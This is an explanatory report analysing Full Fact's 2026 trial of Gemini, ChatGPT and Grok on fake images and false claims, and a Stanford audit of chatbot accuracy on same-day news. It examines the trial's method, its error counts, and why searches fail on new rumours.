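# Full Fact's 2026 trial of AI chatbots on fake images and false claims

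## Full Fact, AI chatbots and the design of the trial

On 28 August 2026 the British fact-checking charity Full Fact reported that AI chatbots had made 39 "major" errors in five months when its staff asked them about false claims circulating online. The staff questioned three of Google's Gemini models, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X. Several of the wrong answers treated an AI-generated picture as a real photograph or placed real footage in the wrong country. Full Fact then published articles on the claims and asked again. Some answers were now right, often citing Full Fact's article, but others were still wrong. Full Fact concluded that nobody should treat these systems as a foolproof way to check a claim, especially while news is breaking.

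### How Full Fact works

Full Fact is a registered charity with an office in London and a cross-party board. It dates its mission to 2010, when its founders thought newsrooms were spreading unsupported claims and no independent body in the UK dealt with the problem. It writes fact checks, which are published articles that assess a specific claim against evidence. It also asks people to correct the record, builds AI tools and campaigns for what it calls system changes, according to its annual report (Full Fact, 2026).

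Staff choose claims of public interest and give priority to those with the most potential to harm people's lives. According to Full Fact's *How we fact check*, that can mean a claim that has spread widely online, features prominently in newspapers or broadcasts, or is repeated by a party's candidates. A researcher works out what the claim means and assumes, then normally contacts whoever made it and gathers evidence, aiming for at least two sources on the central point. Sometimes the researcher also consults outside experts. A second researcher reviews every article before it appears.

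The trial drew its questions from this same work, so the chatbots faced claims that Full Fact had already thought worth an article. The errors Full Fact reported concern claims that were mostly new and mostly false. These are probably harder than the average question people ask a chatbot, so even a complete set of results would be a poor guide to how often chatbots are wrong in general.

### Who pays for it, and what it stands to gain

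Full Fact's income in 2025 was £3,054,478, according to its *Funding* page. Individual donors gave £426,692. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, paid £342,712 for fact checks of posts on its platforms, and Facebook UK gave £64,167 towards AI tools for fact checkers in Africa. The Meta and Facebook UK payments made up about 13% of the year's income. The rest came mostly from charitable foundations, other fact-checking bodies and Google.

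In 2019 Full Fact was a joint winner of a Google competition for socially useful AI and received a $2 million grant, as journalism.co.uk reported in *Full Fact secures $2 million Google AI grant to fight misinformation*. Seven Google developers also volunteered with the charity for six months and helped build software that detects claims by leading politicians and matches them with similar claims in the media and in parliamentary records. By 2024 Google was providing more than £1 million a year, directly or through funds it supports, out of the charity's total income of £2.9 million.

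In October 2025 Full Fact (2025) announced that Google had cut or declined to renew all of that support, and said it thought Google and other American technology companies felt a need to please the US administration. Its funding page still lists £360,109 from Google sources for 2025, about 12% of income, presumably received before the cut. At the end of that year Full Fact cut 11 jobs, around a quarter of its workforce. Tobitt (2026), in *Cost cuts and new donors help Full Fact weather loss of £1m*, quoted its head of public affairs, Mark Frankel, as saying that Google was no longer "actively funding" the work and that Full Fact hoped it would return. Full Fact still receives $10,000 of free Google advertising a month under a general scheme for charities, and it uses SynthID, Google's hidden watermark for AI-generated material, when it examines suspect images.

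All this gives Full Fact a stake in the trial's conclusion. It employs people to do a job that some users now hand to chatbots, and its article on the trial advises readers that chatbots cannot replace fact checkers. It was also building a benchmark, a fixed set of questions and scoring rules for measuring AI models over time. In June 2026 Tobitt reported a £400,000 grant for the benchmark's first year from the Patrick J McGovern Foundation, an American funder. Full Fact presents the trial as part of the case for the benchmark on the page that introduces the project, *A benchmark for AI to build trust*.

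Full Fact began testing Google's models about four months after announcing that it had lost Google's funding, so a reader might suspect a grudge. But Full Fact openly hopes the funding will return, which also gives it a reason to be lenient. It does not oppose AI in general. Its own tools use generative AI to find misinformation, and Full Fact (2025) reports that people in 40 countries have used them.

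The charity has some safeguards against pressure from donors. It names everyone who gives more than £25,000 a year, accepts no charitable donations from government and forbids funders to interfere, under its *Donation refusal policy*. Its staff also add a disclosure when a fact check concerns a funder. The article on the trial, an analysis rather than a fact check, contains no such disclosure about Google.

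These interests give little reason to doubt Full Fact's verdicts on the underlying claims, because anyone can look into, for example, whether a video shows a fire in Glasgow or in Tel Aviv. The interests matter more where outsiders must rely on Full Fact alone, such as for which wrong answers it counted as major and how many correct answers it left out of its account.

### What a chatbot is, and who uses one for news

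A large language model (LLM) is an AI system trained to predict text. Its developer feeds it an enormous amount of writing and adjusts its internal numbers until it is good at predicting the next word or fragment of a word. Companies build chatbots on LLMs so that people can ask questions in conversation. ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok are all chatbots, though Google and xAI also use the names Gemini and Grok for the underlying models.

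A model's training data ends at some date, so it doesn't cover a rumour that appeared this morning. To check such a claim, a chatbot needs web search, which lets it retrieve web pages while it answers and draw on their text. If web search is off or finds nothing useful, the model has only its training to work from, but it may well produce a fluent answer anyway.

Full Fact used application programming interfaces (APIs) throughout the trial. Software developers use an API to let a program send questions to a model and get answers back, whereas most people use a chatbot through an app or a website. With an API, the developer picks the model and the settings, and often decides whether to switch on web search. In the app, the company makes most of these choices and adds its own instructions, so the same question can get different answers through the app and the API.

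Surveys differ on how many British people get news from chatbots. In *News Report 2026* (2026), Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, found that 21% of British adults said they used AI tools for news. The Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, at the University of Oxford, put the British figure at 4%, the lowest of any country in its survey, according to The Online Citizen's *Social media overtakes news websites globally as trust falls to record low* (2026). Much of the gap is probably because Ofcom asked about the past month and encouraged people to count news they had merely come across, whereas the Reuters Institute asked about weekly use of chatbots.

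On either measure, only a minority of people in Britain do this, although chatbot use is common. Ofcom's *Passive social media use, AI companionship, and online side hustles* (2026) reported that 54% of UK adults surveyed in autumn 2025 used AI tools for some purpose. Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reported that weekly use for news rose worldwide from 7% to 10% in a year.

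Fewer figures exist on the use that Full Fact set out to test, which is asking a chatbot whether something is true. The same Reuters Institute survey found that, across 45 markets, 33% of people who use chatbots for news ask them to assess how reliable a news source is, a slightly different task from judging a picture or a rumour. Full Fact's *Five lessons from our fact checking in 2025* noted that X users now commonly reply to doubtful posts with "@grok is this true?" Trust in AI tools is still fairly low. In a YouGov poll that Full Fact commissioned in March 2026, 20% of UK adults trusted them to provide accurate and reliable information, compared with 9% for political parties.

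### AI-generated material in Full Fact's own work

The trial concerns both chatbots and the growing amount of fake material that people might ask them about. Gulf Today's *AI deepfakes raise serious concerns for UK democracy* (2026) reports that in November 2024 Full Fact published four fact checks of material it suspected involved AI, and that by October 2025 the number had risen to at least 27. A year later, in Full Fact's *What’s the harm?* (2026), its training manager Joseph O'Leary said that AI-generated false content made up nearly a quarter of everything the charity checks.

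That share covers only the claims Full Fact checks, which it picks for their reach and potential for harm. The proportion among all false claims online could be higher or lower. Some of the growth may reflect staff becoming better at spotting AI or more inclined to look for it.

Full Fact and the University of Westminster studied how much harm such material does, with funding from the AISI Challenge Fund, a grant scheme of the British government's AI Security Institute. For Full Fact's *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK*, the researchers collected 112 pieces of AI-generated or AI-altered misinformation that people in the UK had seen between 1 January 2025 and 31 March 2026, including videos, fabricated audio, manipulated images and false statements by chatbots. They assessed each item with a harm-risk model from an earlier four-year project. The model sets out specific consequences that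 a false claim could have, including social unrest, financial loss to scams and damage to health.

The researchers judged that 94 of the 112 items (84%) created a substantively false or misleading understanding, while the other 18 were only narrowly inaccurate. They found a substantive potential to cause or contribute to one of the model's specific harms in 46 items (41%), and little or no such potential in the remaining 66. These are judgements about potential, so an item could be among the 46 without evidence that it had hurt anyone. The researchers described the collection as a snapshot that does not cover all the AI-generated falsehoods of the period, so the percentages do not apply to AI fakes in general.

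### The procedure, step by step

Full Fact started the trial in February 2026 with two aims. It wanted to see how LLMs respond to misinformation, and what effect its own articles have on the answers people get. The routine ran alongside the normal writing of a fact check:

1. The reporter drafted a neutrally phrased question about the claim, of the sort a reader might reasonably ask a chatbot.
2. Just before the article came out, Full Fact put the question to the models. This was the first round.
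3. Staff assessed whether the answers were accurate.
4. After publication, Full Fact put the same question to the chatbots again, in a second round, and looked for changes.

To test one rumour, Full Fact asked whether Prince William had challenged Sadiq Khan, the mayor of London, over the city's priorities. A model could answer that from text alone, but many other claims rested on a picture or video, and for those the form of the question matters more. OpenAI told Full Fact that prompts had contained links to social media posts instead of the image or video files. Full Fact included that remark among the companies' replies but did not mention the links in its own description of the method.

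The first round is cleverly timed. It takes place just before Full Fact publishes its correction, when the false claim is already spreading, so the chatbot has less information to draw on than it will a few days later. This is also when readers are likely to ask about the claim.

The second round is harder to interpret. If a chatbot changes its answer and cites Full Fact's article, the article is fairly clearly the cause. If it changes its answer without a citation, another outlet may have published a correction in the meantime, or the model may simply have answered differently the second time, as LLMs often do. Full Fact would have needed a comparison group to separate these possibilities, such as questions it asked twice before publishing anything, but it doesn't describe one.

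Full Fact tested five models, three of them from Google. It could not tell which versions of Gemini people were using in apps or online, so it sampled Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Flash models are faster and cheaper, while Google recommends its Pro models for complex tasks. The other two were Grok 4 and what Full Fact calls ChatGPT 5, presumably the model that OpenAI offers to developers as GPT-5. Google and OpenAI objected to the use of APIs, and Google also objected to the age of the Gemini models.

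The trial tested three Gemini models but only one model from each other developer, so a plain count of errors by company would be unfair to Google. Full Fact accessed ChatGPT 5 and Grok 4 "without specifying any particular model". Companies sometimes update the system behind a general model name, so the version that answered in February may not have been the one that answered in June. Full Fact did not say why it left out other chatbots, such as Microsoft's Copilot or Meta AI, which is made by Full Fact's largest corporate funder.

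### What Full Fact did not publish

The most serious omission is the number of claims tested. Full Fact listed errors without giving this total, so nobody can calculate an error rate for the whole trial or for any one model. Putting 40 claims to all five models would have produced 200 answers in the first round, while 400 claims would have produced 2,000, and the same list of errors would then mean a much lower error rate.

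Full Fact also did not state how many times it asked each model each question in a round. An LLM can give different answers to the same question, so a single wrong answer might be one the model nearly always gives or a one-off. Full Fact addressed this in a later benchmark project. For the project's first report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, staff asked leading models the same questions every day for ten weeks and assessed repeated responses to 22 of those questions.

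The exact prompts are also missing. Full Fact calls its questions neutrally phrased, and the example about Prince William fits that description, but small differences in wording could matter a lot for images. "Is this photo real?" is a question about authenticity, whereas a model could answer "What does this photo show?" by describing the scene without assessing whether it might be fake. Readers can find the questions and Full Fact's reference answers in the benchmark report's appendix.

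Full Fact also did not describe its search settings. At least some models evidently had web access, because Grok and a Gemini model cited newly published fact checks in the second round, and one Gemini model supplied links to fake news articles as evidence. It is unclear whether web search was on for every model and every question. This matters because a model that gives a wrong answer after misreading search results has failed in a different way from one that could not search.

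Full Fact did not say how serious an error had to be to count as "major". Its list includes a fake image of an Iranian children's funeral that two models identified as a real photograph, and an AI-generated picture of a political rally that ChatGPT identified as a car boot sale. The second answer is wrong, but it is unlikely to persuade anyone that the rally happened. Full Fact also did not explain who decided which errors were major, whether a second person reviewed those decisions, as happens with its fact checks, or how many lesser errors it left off the list.

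## The 39 errors: which models and what kinds

Full Fact's article ends with a bulleted list of the 39 errors, 33 from the first round and six from the second. All six second-round errors involve claims already covered by the first-round errors, so the list covers only 33 different claims.

A line can also cover more than one model. After a passenger was nearly sucked out of a Ryanair window in July 2026, an AI-generated picture of the damage spread online, according to Full Fact's *Fake image of Ryanair plane after passenger was nearly sucked out*. Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro all misidentified it as a real photograph. Full Fact gave this one line, so it is one listed error but contains three wrong answers, one from each model.

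By that count, the five models gave 60 wrong answers in the first round: 23 from Grok, 11 from Gemini 2.5 Flash, 10 from Gemini 2.5 Pro, nine from ChatGPT and seven from Gemini 3.1 Pro. They gave seven more in the second round: three from Grok, two from Gemini 3.1 Pro, one from each of the older Gemini models and none from ChatGPT. The headline figure of 39 is therefore higher than the number of claims involved but well below the total of 67 wrong answers.

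Most of the 33 first-round lines name only one or two models. Sixteen name one, nine name two, six name three and two name four. Grok is the model named in ten of the 16 single-model lines. No line names all five models, so if Full Fact put every claim to every model, at least one avoided a major error each time.

### The errors by kind

The table below sorts the wrong answers from the first round by category and model. Full Fact did not categorise its list.

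| Kind of error | Listed errors | Wrong answers | Grok | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | ChatGPT | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake or edited image or video taken as real | 14 | 28 | 13 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Real footage or picture given the wrong place, date or event | 10 | 23 | 7 | 4 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Fiction taken as real footage | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Real video called AI-generated | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
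| False account of a statement, event or document | 6 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **33** | **60** | **23** | **11** | **10** | **9** | **7** |

Pictures and video account for 27 of the 33 lines and 54 of the 60 wrong answers. Full Fact's headline also mentions wars and "royal fall outs". Six lines involve Israel or Iran, but only one involves the royal family. British politics and street protests make up much of the rest.

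Of the 14 fakes, nine were still images and five were videos. Grok accepted all five videos as real, and the only other model to accept any of them was Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was wrong about clips of Muslims praying in London streets. Errors on the still images were more evenly spread, with eight from Grok, five from ChatGPT, four from Gemini 2.5 Pro, three from Gemini 2.5 Flash and two from Gemini 3.1 Pro. The other models may have replied that they couldn't watch the videos, which would presumably not count as a major error, so these results don't establish that they are good at spotting fake video.

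Real footage with a false caption generally fooled more models at once than fakes did. Nine of the ten miscaptioned items drew wrong answers from at least two models, whereas six of the 14 fakes fooled only Grok. The models did not always make the same mistake. Shown a traffic jam in Armenia, Grok said that people were trying to leave Crimea because of fuel shortages, while Gemini 2.5 Pro said it was the Burning Man festival in Nevada. At most one of those answers can match the rumour that Full Fact was checking. In at least six of the 60 wrong answers, the model did not endorse the false claim but said something else that was untrue. That is less harmful than confirming the rumour for a user deciding whether to share a post, but the totals count both kinds of mistake equally.

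### Lines that could go elsewhere

Several errors could reasonably go in a different row of the table. Gemini 2.5 Flash said that City of York Council had published statements calling flag displays distressing and, to some people, racist. The table lists this as an error about a statement because the model was wrong about what the council had said. It could equally go with the fake images, because the claim had spread as a picture of a supposed council notice, as Full Fact's *No evidence that viral image supposedly showing York council statement on flags* (2026) explained.

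Another line is about a Manchester City Council notice approving an office lease. People shared images of it as proof that preparations for Number 10 North, a Downing Street unit in Manchester, had begun before Andy Burnham's election to Parliament. The notice was genuine, but the council told Full Fact that it concerned a different part of the building. Giving a real document a false meaning is similar to putting a false caption on a real video. If both lines were moved, the table would have 15 fakes, 11 cases of real material with a false description and four errors about statements or events.

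The two cases of fiction are a clip from a video game and a scene from an Egyptian television series, both of which ChatGPT took for real footage involving Israel. They could be grouped with the miscaptioned footage, since a false caption would be enough to mislead people with them. The video that Gemini 3.1 Pro called AI-generated could be grouped there too. It shows a market fire in the United Arab Emirates in 2020, and Full Fact describes it as miscaptioned, so the model may have steered users away from a false claim for the wrong reason. The video has its own row here because doubting real footage is the opposite mistake from believing a fake.

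The largest row also mixes different kinds of fake. Full Fact lists a picture shared by the Reform UK politician Lee Anderson as "AI-generated", but it was an altered photograph. An expert in media forensics concluded that someone had used AI to replace the campaign banner at its centre, according to Full Fact's *Row over ‘Jimmy Savile’ banner images in Makerfield by-election* (2026). Checking a mostly genuine photograph is a different problem for a model from checking an image of a scene that never existed.

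The scene in Full Fact's *Fake image of ‘anti-Reform’ rally in Wigan shared ahead of by-election* never existed. Only Grok called the picture real. ChatGPT wrongly described it as a car boot sale, and Gemini 3.1 Pro as the back of a bus. If those two misdescriptions are excluded, the models took a fake for the real thing 26 times rather than 28.

Two other lines in the list would disappear if Full Fact had marked only the answer to its question. Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked about Prince William, and Grok, asked about the New York mayor Zohran Mamdani, each got the main point right but then added something false. Without those lines, the first round would have 31 listed errors and 58 wrong answers. Counting them seems fair, since a user reads the whole reply, but it means longer answers have more chances to be listed as errors.

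None of this changes the broad picture. However one sorts the doubtful lines, most of the listed errors concern images and video.

### Why no error rate follows

Full Fact listed only wrong answers, so its list alone doesn't give an error rate, which also depends on the total number of answers. If it put 60 claims to all five models, once each, 60 wrong answers out of 300 would be an error rate of 20%. If it put 150 claims to them, the same 60 wrong answers out of 750 would be 8%. These figures are hypothetical, and the published list is equally consistent with either rate.

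The rate of major errors was probably below 36%. The list covers 33 claims, so Full Fact must have tested at least that many. Five models answering 33 questions once each would give 165 answers, and 60 major errors would be 36% of those. The rate could be that high only if every claim Full Fact tested had produced a major error from at least one model, which seems unlikely.

For the other end of the range, Full Fact's *Annual Review 2025* reports more than 643 fact checks that year, or about 268 in five months. If Full Fact had kept up that pace in 2026 and put every claim to all five models, it would have received about 1,340 answers, and the rate would be about 4.5%. The charity may well have published fewer fact checks after its job cuts, and it may also have left some claims out of the trial, since it said only that it asked "routinely".

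So the rate of major errors in the first round was probably between 4% and 36%, assuming each model answered each question once. Someone could reasonably use a tool with a 4% error rate as a first check on a rumour, but would be unwise to use one with a 36% rate at all. Full Fact could narrow the range by publishing a single number. It has promised to publish the full results of its later benchmark.

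Even then, the result would cover only the errors Full Fact called major, so the share of answers with any error could be higher.

### Why the totals do not rank the models

Grok gave more than three times as many wrong answers as Gemini 3.1 Pro. If all five models had answered the same questions under the same conditions, these totals would be enough to rank them by error rate, even though the number of claims is missing, because every total would have the same denominator.

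Nobody outside Full Fact can tell whether it tested the models under the same conditions. Full Fact did not state that every model received every question, and the search settings are unknown. If only some models could open the social media links that OpenAI mentioned, the models' results are not directly comparable.

Full Fact also did not explain how it treated a model that declined to answer. Readers therefore can't tell from the list of errors whether a model with few errors often answered correctly or often replied "I can't verify this", which would be far less useful.

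The numbers are small, so chance could also explain some of the differences. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave 11 wrong answers and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave seven. Both were wrong on three claims. Of these two models, only Flash was wrong on another eight, and only 3.1 Pro on another four. Two equally reliable models could easily produce a split of eight to four. The other small gaps between the Gemini models and ChatGPT could also be due to chance, so the list isn't good evidence that the newer Gemini model did better than the older ones, though that is plausible.

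Grok's higher error count is harder to explain by chance. Grok was wrong and Gemini 3.1 Pro was not on 21 claims, while the reverse happened on only five. If the two models had been equally likely to be the one that was wrong, a split at least that uneven would occur about once in 400 trials. Something other than chance probably explains the difference, but it could be a weaker model, different search settings or a greater tendency to give a verdict where other models declined. The list is a reason to test Grok properly, but it doesn't show that Grok was the worst of the five.

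Grouping the models by company changes the order. Google's three models together gave 28 wrong answers, while Grok alone gave 23. By number of lines, Grok appears in 23 of the 33, at least one Gemini model in 21, and ChatGPT in nine. Someone arguing for or against a particular company could pick whichever count suited their case.

### Which claims reach a fact checker

Full Fact (2025), in *How does the Full Fact team choose what to fact check?*, acknowledged that staff can go through only a "tiny fraction" of what politicians, newspapers and social media users put out. They consider a claim's reach, its potential for harm and how misleading it is, as well as whether it is new, going viral or related to breaking news.

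Several of these criteria make a claim harder for a chatbot to check. Reliable reports on a new claim may be scarce, and if the claim has gone viral, a web search may turn up many posts repeating it. A claim that has spread widely has also usually persuaded many people, so obvious fakes are less likely to reach the trial. Some of these cases are difficult for professionals too. Full Fact consulted an outside expert about the picture that Anderson shared.

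The mix of true and false claims affects a model's error rate as much as the claims' difficulty does. A model that tends to agree with captions would usually be right about ordinary news photographs, because most of their captions are true, but it would be wrong most of the time on a set of mostly false claims. The trial is good at exposing this tendency but provides little evidence of how often it misleads people in everyday use.

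The choice of claims also affects which kinds of error appear. When Full Fact chooses what to check, it considers whether a claim falls under its partnership with Meta, for which it rates false pictures, videos and stories on Facebook. Its articles on the Ryanair window and the Wigan rally were part of that work. The many visual errors in the trial may therefore partly reflect the many visual claims, and they don't prove that chatbots handle pictures worse than text.

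Full Fact describes at least ten of the 33 listed claims (30%) as involving images or videos made or altered with AI. The share in the charity's work in general is nearly a quarter. If the trial had the same mix, AI fakes were only slightly over-represented among the claims that at least one model got wrong.

Full Fact's later benchmark used a broader set of questions, from simple facts to contested topics such as voter ID and asylum support. Full Fact found that the models answered many of them reliably and accurately. Most questions people ask chatbots are probably closer to these than to questions about a newly viral picture.

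The trial's questions are fairly realistic, though, for people who ask Grok whether a post on X is true. They tend to ask because something about the post looks doubtful, and often while it is still spreading. Their questions will include more true claims and more trivial claims than Full Fact's list, but they are much closer to the trial's questions than a question about voter ID is.

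## How a chatbot answers a question about a new claim

In January 2026, videos appeared on TikTok in which a newsreader described Prince William publicly challenging Sadiq Khan over London's priorities, and by February they were also on Facebook. Full Fact, in *Prince William has not challenged Sadiq Khan over London’s priorities* (2026), found no credible report of the remarks, and nothing in the prince's official diary resembling the community event where he had supposedly made them. When Full Fact put the claim to the chatbots, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly replied that there were no such reports. It then falsely added that King Charles had intervened in London's affairs and expressed concerns about the mayor's policies, and it linked to fake news articles as evidence.

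This is one of six first-round errors about a statement, an event or a document. A model could have got all six right without recognising anything in a picture, so they are good cases for tracing how a chatbot answers a question.

### From question to answer

A chatbot with web search answers a question in roughly five steps. It decides whether to search, writes the search terms, receives pages, picks the ones to rely on and writes an answer.

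The model can either answer straight away or write a search request, which the surrounding software passes to a search engine. *Gemini Takes the Lead*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, lists Google search among the tools Gemini 3.1 Pro can use, but a model might not use the tool even when a developer has switched it on.

*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) lists September 2024 as the end of GPT-5's training data and November 2024 as the end of Grok 4's. Without a search, models with those dates have no information about Andy Burnham's election to Parliament or anything else from 2026. This may explain Grok's incorrect answer in the trial's second round that Zohran Mamdani was not the mayor of New York. He took office in January 2026.

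Companies can also influence this decision through the instructions they give their chatbots. In its published instructions, xAI tells Grok that its knowledge has "no strict knowledge cutoff", which could discourage the model from treating what it learned in training as out of date. Anthropic gives its chatbot Claude a cutoff and tells it to warn users that it may not know about later events. Suzgun and colleagues quote both sets of instructions but don't claim that the wording explains differences in accuracy.

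If the model does search, its search terms largely determine what it can find. A post on 13 February claimed that Katie Hopkins, a right-wing commentator, had "unleashed hell in the Commons today" by accusing Muslim MPs of political interference. Gemini 2.5 Flash told Full Fact that Hopkins had reportedly confronted the MPs. Full Fact pointed out in *Katie Hopkins didn’t confront Muslim MPs in the House of Commons* that she is not an MP, that Hansard, the official record of Parliament, contains no such speech, and that the Commons was in recess that day.

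All of that was available before Full Fact wrote its article. A model could have found it by looking up the parliamentary calendar, but a search for the claim would probably have returned the post and its copies. The model's answer included the phrase "unleashed hell", so it had probably found one of these, unless the phrase was in Full Fact's question. Full Fact did not establish whether the model searched or what it searched for.

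Next, the search engine returns pages, and the software adds text from them to the model's input. Reliable pages may be missing because some publishers restrict AI companies' access to their sites, which people who run fake news sites presumably don't want to do. The BBC restricts access and has threatened legal action against AI firms that take its content without permission. Suzgun and colleagues found that Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers, GPT-5 in 0.2% and Claude 4.5 Sonnet in none.

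The model then has to choose between the pages. A fake article has a headline, names and quotations just as a real one does, so the model has to rely on clues such as the site's name and whether anyone else has reported the same thing. These clues can mislead it. *AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025) describes chatbots that repeated claims from the "Boston Times" and the "Flagstaff Post", Russian propaganda sites with names like those of local newspapers.

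Finally, the model composes an answer from the question, the pages and its training. This process does not guarantee a good source for every sentence. Gemini's answer was correct up to the end of its discussion of Prince William. The error about King Charles that followed probably arose in these last two steps, because invented clashes between the King and the mayor are common. Full Fact's *No, King Charles has not used ancient royal power* debunks videos in which the King froze Khan's powers under a non-existent "sovereign safeguard authority". Its *False claims Sadiq Khan cancelled non-existent royal ‘garden bridge ceremony’ circulate online* covers another invented dispute. Gemini may well have retrieved stories like these and used them as background, but Full Fact did not identify the linked articles or establish why the model relied on them.

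### When nobody has published the truth yet

Sadeghi explains that Microsoft researchers use the term "data void" for a subject on which the available information is "limited, non-existent, or deeply problematic". One example is Jepp Hansen, an invented Danish fighter pilot. In January 2025 Russian state media circulated a claim that Hansen had died in a Russian strike while training Ukrainian forces. Until then, searches for the name had found only an obscure 19th-century immigrant to America, so the fabricated story was almost the only information online about a pilot of that name. Several chatbots repeated it as fact.

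Most invented claims start out in a data void, because whoever invents the claim publishes first and other people repeat it, while journalists rarely report that something did not happen until the rumour has spread widely enough to justify an article. NewsGuard (2025), an American company that rates the reliability of news sites, blamed some chatbot errors on false claims that spread before accurate reporting was available.

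In this situation, a model has to interpret the lack of reports. If Prince William had publicly attacked the mayor of London, every national newspaper would have covered it, so the lack of coverage is strong evidence that he didn't. Gemini got that part right. A lack of national coverage is much weaker evidence against a notice from a single council, because most newspapers would ignore a genuine one too.

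A data void can last much longer than a few hours. The fake City of York Council notice about flags was on X by 7 June 2026, and Full Fact published its article on 23 July, more than six weeks later. A local MP had replied on X, calling the notice "AI misinformation", and the person who posted it had agreed, but a chatbot could easily miss an exchange like that. Gemini 2.5 Flash attributed the notice's words to the council.

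Genuine material may have made the notice more believable. In September 2025 the council had announced that it would remove flags from public infrastructure, and its leader, Claire Douglas, had said that flying the flag reminded some residents of racism and persecution. YHRCN, a human rights network in the city, had published a statement on flags. A model that found this material could have taken it as support for the notice, though Full Fact didn't establish that this happened.

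Even a perfect search might not have settled the question about the Manchester office lease. On 10 June the city council approved a lease on a vacant second-floor suite in Heron House for an unnamed tenant. Burnham won his seat on 18 June and announced Number 10 North on 29 June, and its first home was in the same building. Social media users concluded from this that the government had arranged the office before the election. Roch Valley Radio's *Number 10 North fact check* reported that hundreds of thousands of people had seen the claims. Grok accepted the lease notice as evidence for the claims.

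Full Fact got the missing information by asking the council and the Cabinet Office. The suite was for a public body unconnected with Number 10, while Number 10 North used offices elsewhere in the building that the government was already leasing. If no one had published this when Full Fact questioned Grok, the chatbot couldn't have found it. But its mistake was probably in its reasoning, because it could still have answered that the notice named no tenant and so didn't prove the claim.

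### How often the search goes wrong

Full Fact published too little to show which step fails most often. The best evidence comes from an audit by Suzgun and colleagues, most of whom work at Stanford University. From 9 to 22 February 2026, they tested six chatbots on same-day news from six BBC services, one in English for the US and Canada and the others in Arabic, French, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. Gemini 3 Flash wrote 25 multiple-choice questions a day for each service, each with five options. Most asked for a detail such as a figure, a place or the source of a quotation. The test produced 2,100 questions and 12,600 answers. The researchers used APIs, as Full Fact did, and kept web search on.

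Four of the six chatbots answered more than 90% of the questions correctly. Gemini 3 Flash got 95.6% right, just ahead of Grok 4 on 95.0%, while Google's larger Gemini 3 Pro managed 93.7% and Claude 4.5 Sonnet 90.4%. GPT-5 scored 85.0% and the older, smaller GPT-4o mini scored 69.0%. The top scores are impressive for events reported within the previous day, but multiple choice makes the task easier. On one day in April, the researchers asked the same questions with and without the options, and accuracy fell from about 87% to about 70% without them. The lower figure is closer to what Full Fact was testing, since a user who asks about a rumour doesn't offer five possible answers.

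The audit found 1,497 errors. In 38.8% of them, the model did not retrieve enough relevant material. In another 32.7%, it found a page on the right topic but with different details, and based its answer on that page. For example, a BBC Hindi article put Indian sailors at 7% of the world's merchant seafarers. One model found an English-language industry site that gave 10–12%, and answered 10%. The model had read that site correctly, but the question was about the BBC article.

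Failures after the search were less common. In 8.2% of errors, the model set aside what it had found in favor of its own reasoning or prior beliefs, and in 3.3% it misread the correct source. Another 9.2% were answers in an unusable format, which are not really factual errors. Excluding these, the two search-related categories account for 79% of the remaining errors.

These percentages are approximate. Three AI models sorted the errors by majority vote and agreed unanimously on only 54.5% of them. Gemini 3 Pro, one of the three, was also being tested. A tested model can also contribute to a failed search, because it writes the search terms and chooses between the results.

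Stronger evidence that search matters comes from a test in which the researchers turned it off for the US and Canada questions. Accuracy fell by 31 to 46 percentage points, to between 51% and 61%. Random guessing would have scored 20%. Grok 4's accuracy fell the most, with its errors rising from 0.8 to 12.2 out of 25 daily questions.

Accuracy was also lower when search engines worked less well in the language of the question. It averaged 79.3% on Hindi questions, compared with 89–91% for the other services, and the models cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. The researchers attribute most of the gap to retrieval because the models wrote and reasoned well in Hindi. However, they sent all their questions from servers in the United States, which may have caused English pages to rank higher in the search results.

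The audit has other limits, and Stanford HAI's *Reading Today’s Headlines Through AI* (2026) repeats several of them. The BBC is easy to find online, but its restrictions put law-abiding AI companies at a disadvantage. Gemini 3 Flash wrote the questions and came first, by a margin too small to mean much. The researchers had no human readers answer the same questions for comparison.

The audit's main limitation for studying rumours is that the BBC had already published the answer to every question. In Full Fact's first round, there was often no published correction. The audit therefore measures how well chatbots find recent facts that are available, which is easier than answering when no correction has been published.

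This also helps to explain why Grok did well in the audit but gave the most wrong answers in the trial. Twenty of its 23 wrong answers in the trial's first round were about images or video, and the audit included neither. Grok's heavy dependence on search could be another reason. If its search was off or found nothing for some of Full Fact's questions, its accuracy would have dropped sharply.

### Questions that contain a mistake

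People often get details wrong when they ask about the news. To test the effect, Suzgun and colleagues took 100 questions from the US and Canada set, covering four days of news, and altered one fact in each. For instance, the BBC had described the group of nine people who died in an avalanche near Lake Tahoe. The altered question asked about the six survivors, and the options included the description of the dead. The researchers also added a sixth option, "Insufficient information to answer".

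On the original questions, the four models in this test had scored between 88% and 96%. With false premises they did much worse:

| Model | Correct answers | False premises flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 70% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 55% | 80% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46% | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 19% | 36% |

GPT-5 scored barely above the 17% expected from random guessing. But the low scores partly reflect the format. In both of the researchers' published examples, the only defensible choice is "Insufficient information to answer", so a model could flag the false premise and still lose the point by picking another option. Claude flagged 78% of the false premises but answered only 46% of the questions correctly. In an ordinary conversation, it could give a useful answer by telling the user about the mistake. The share of false premises flagged, in the second column, is therefore probably the better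 guide to what users would experience, and GPT-5 comes last on that too.

The researchers call these results suggestive. They tried only one way of introducing false premises, in English, with 100 questions per model. The drop for GPT-5 is far too large to be due to chance, but the percentages could change considerably with other kinds of mistake.

Full Fact's neutral wording probably avoided this problem, because a question like "Did Prince William challenge Sadiq Khan?" doesn't assume that he did. Someone who already believes the video is more likely to ask *why* the prince challenged him, and to get an answer that assumes the challenge happened. The trial may therefore make chatbots look more reliable than they are for such users.

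### Guessing and declining

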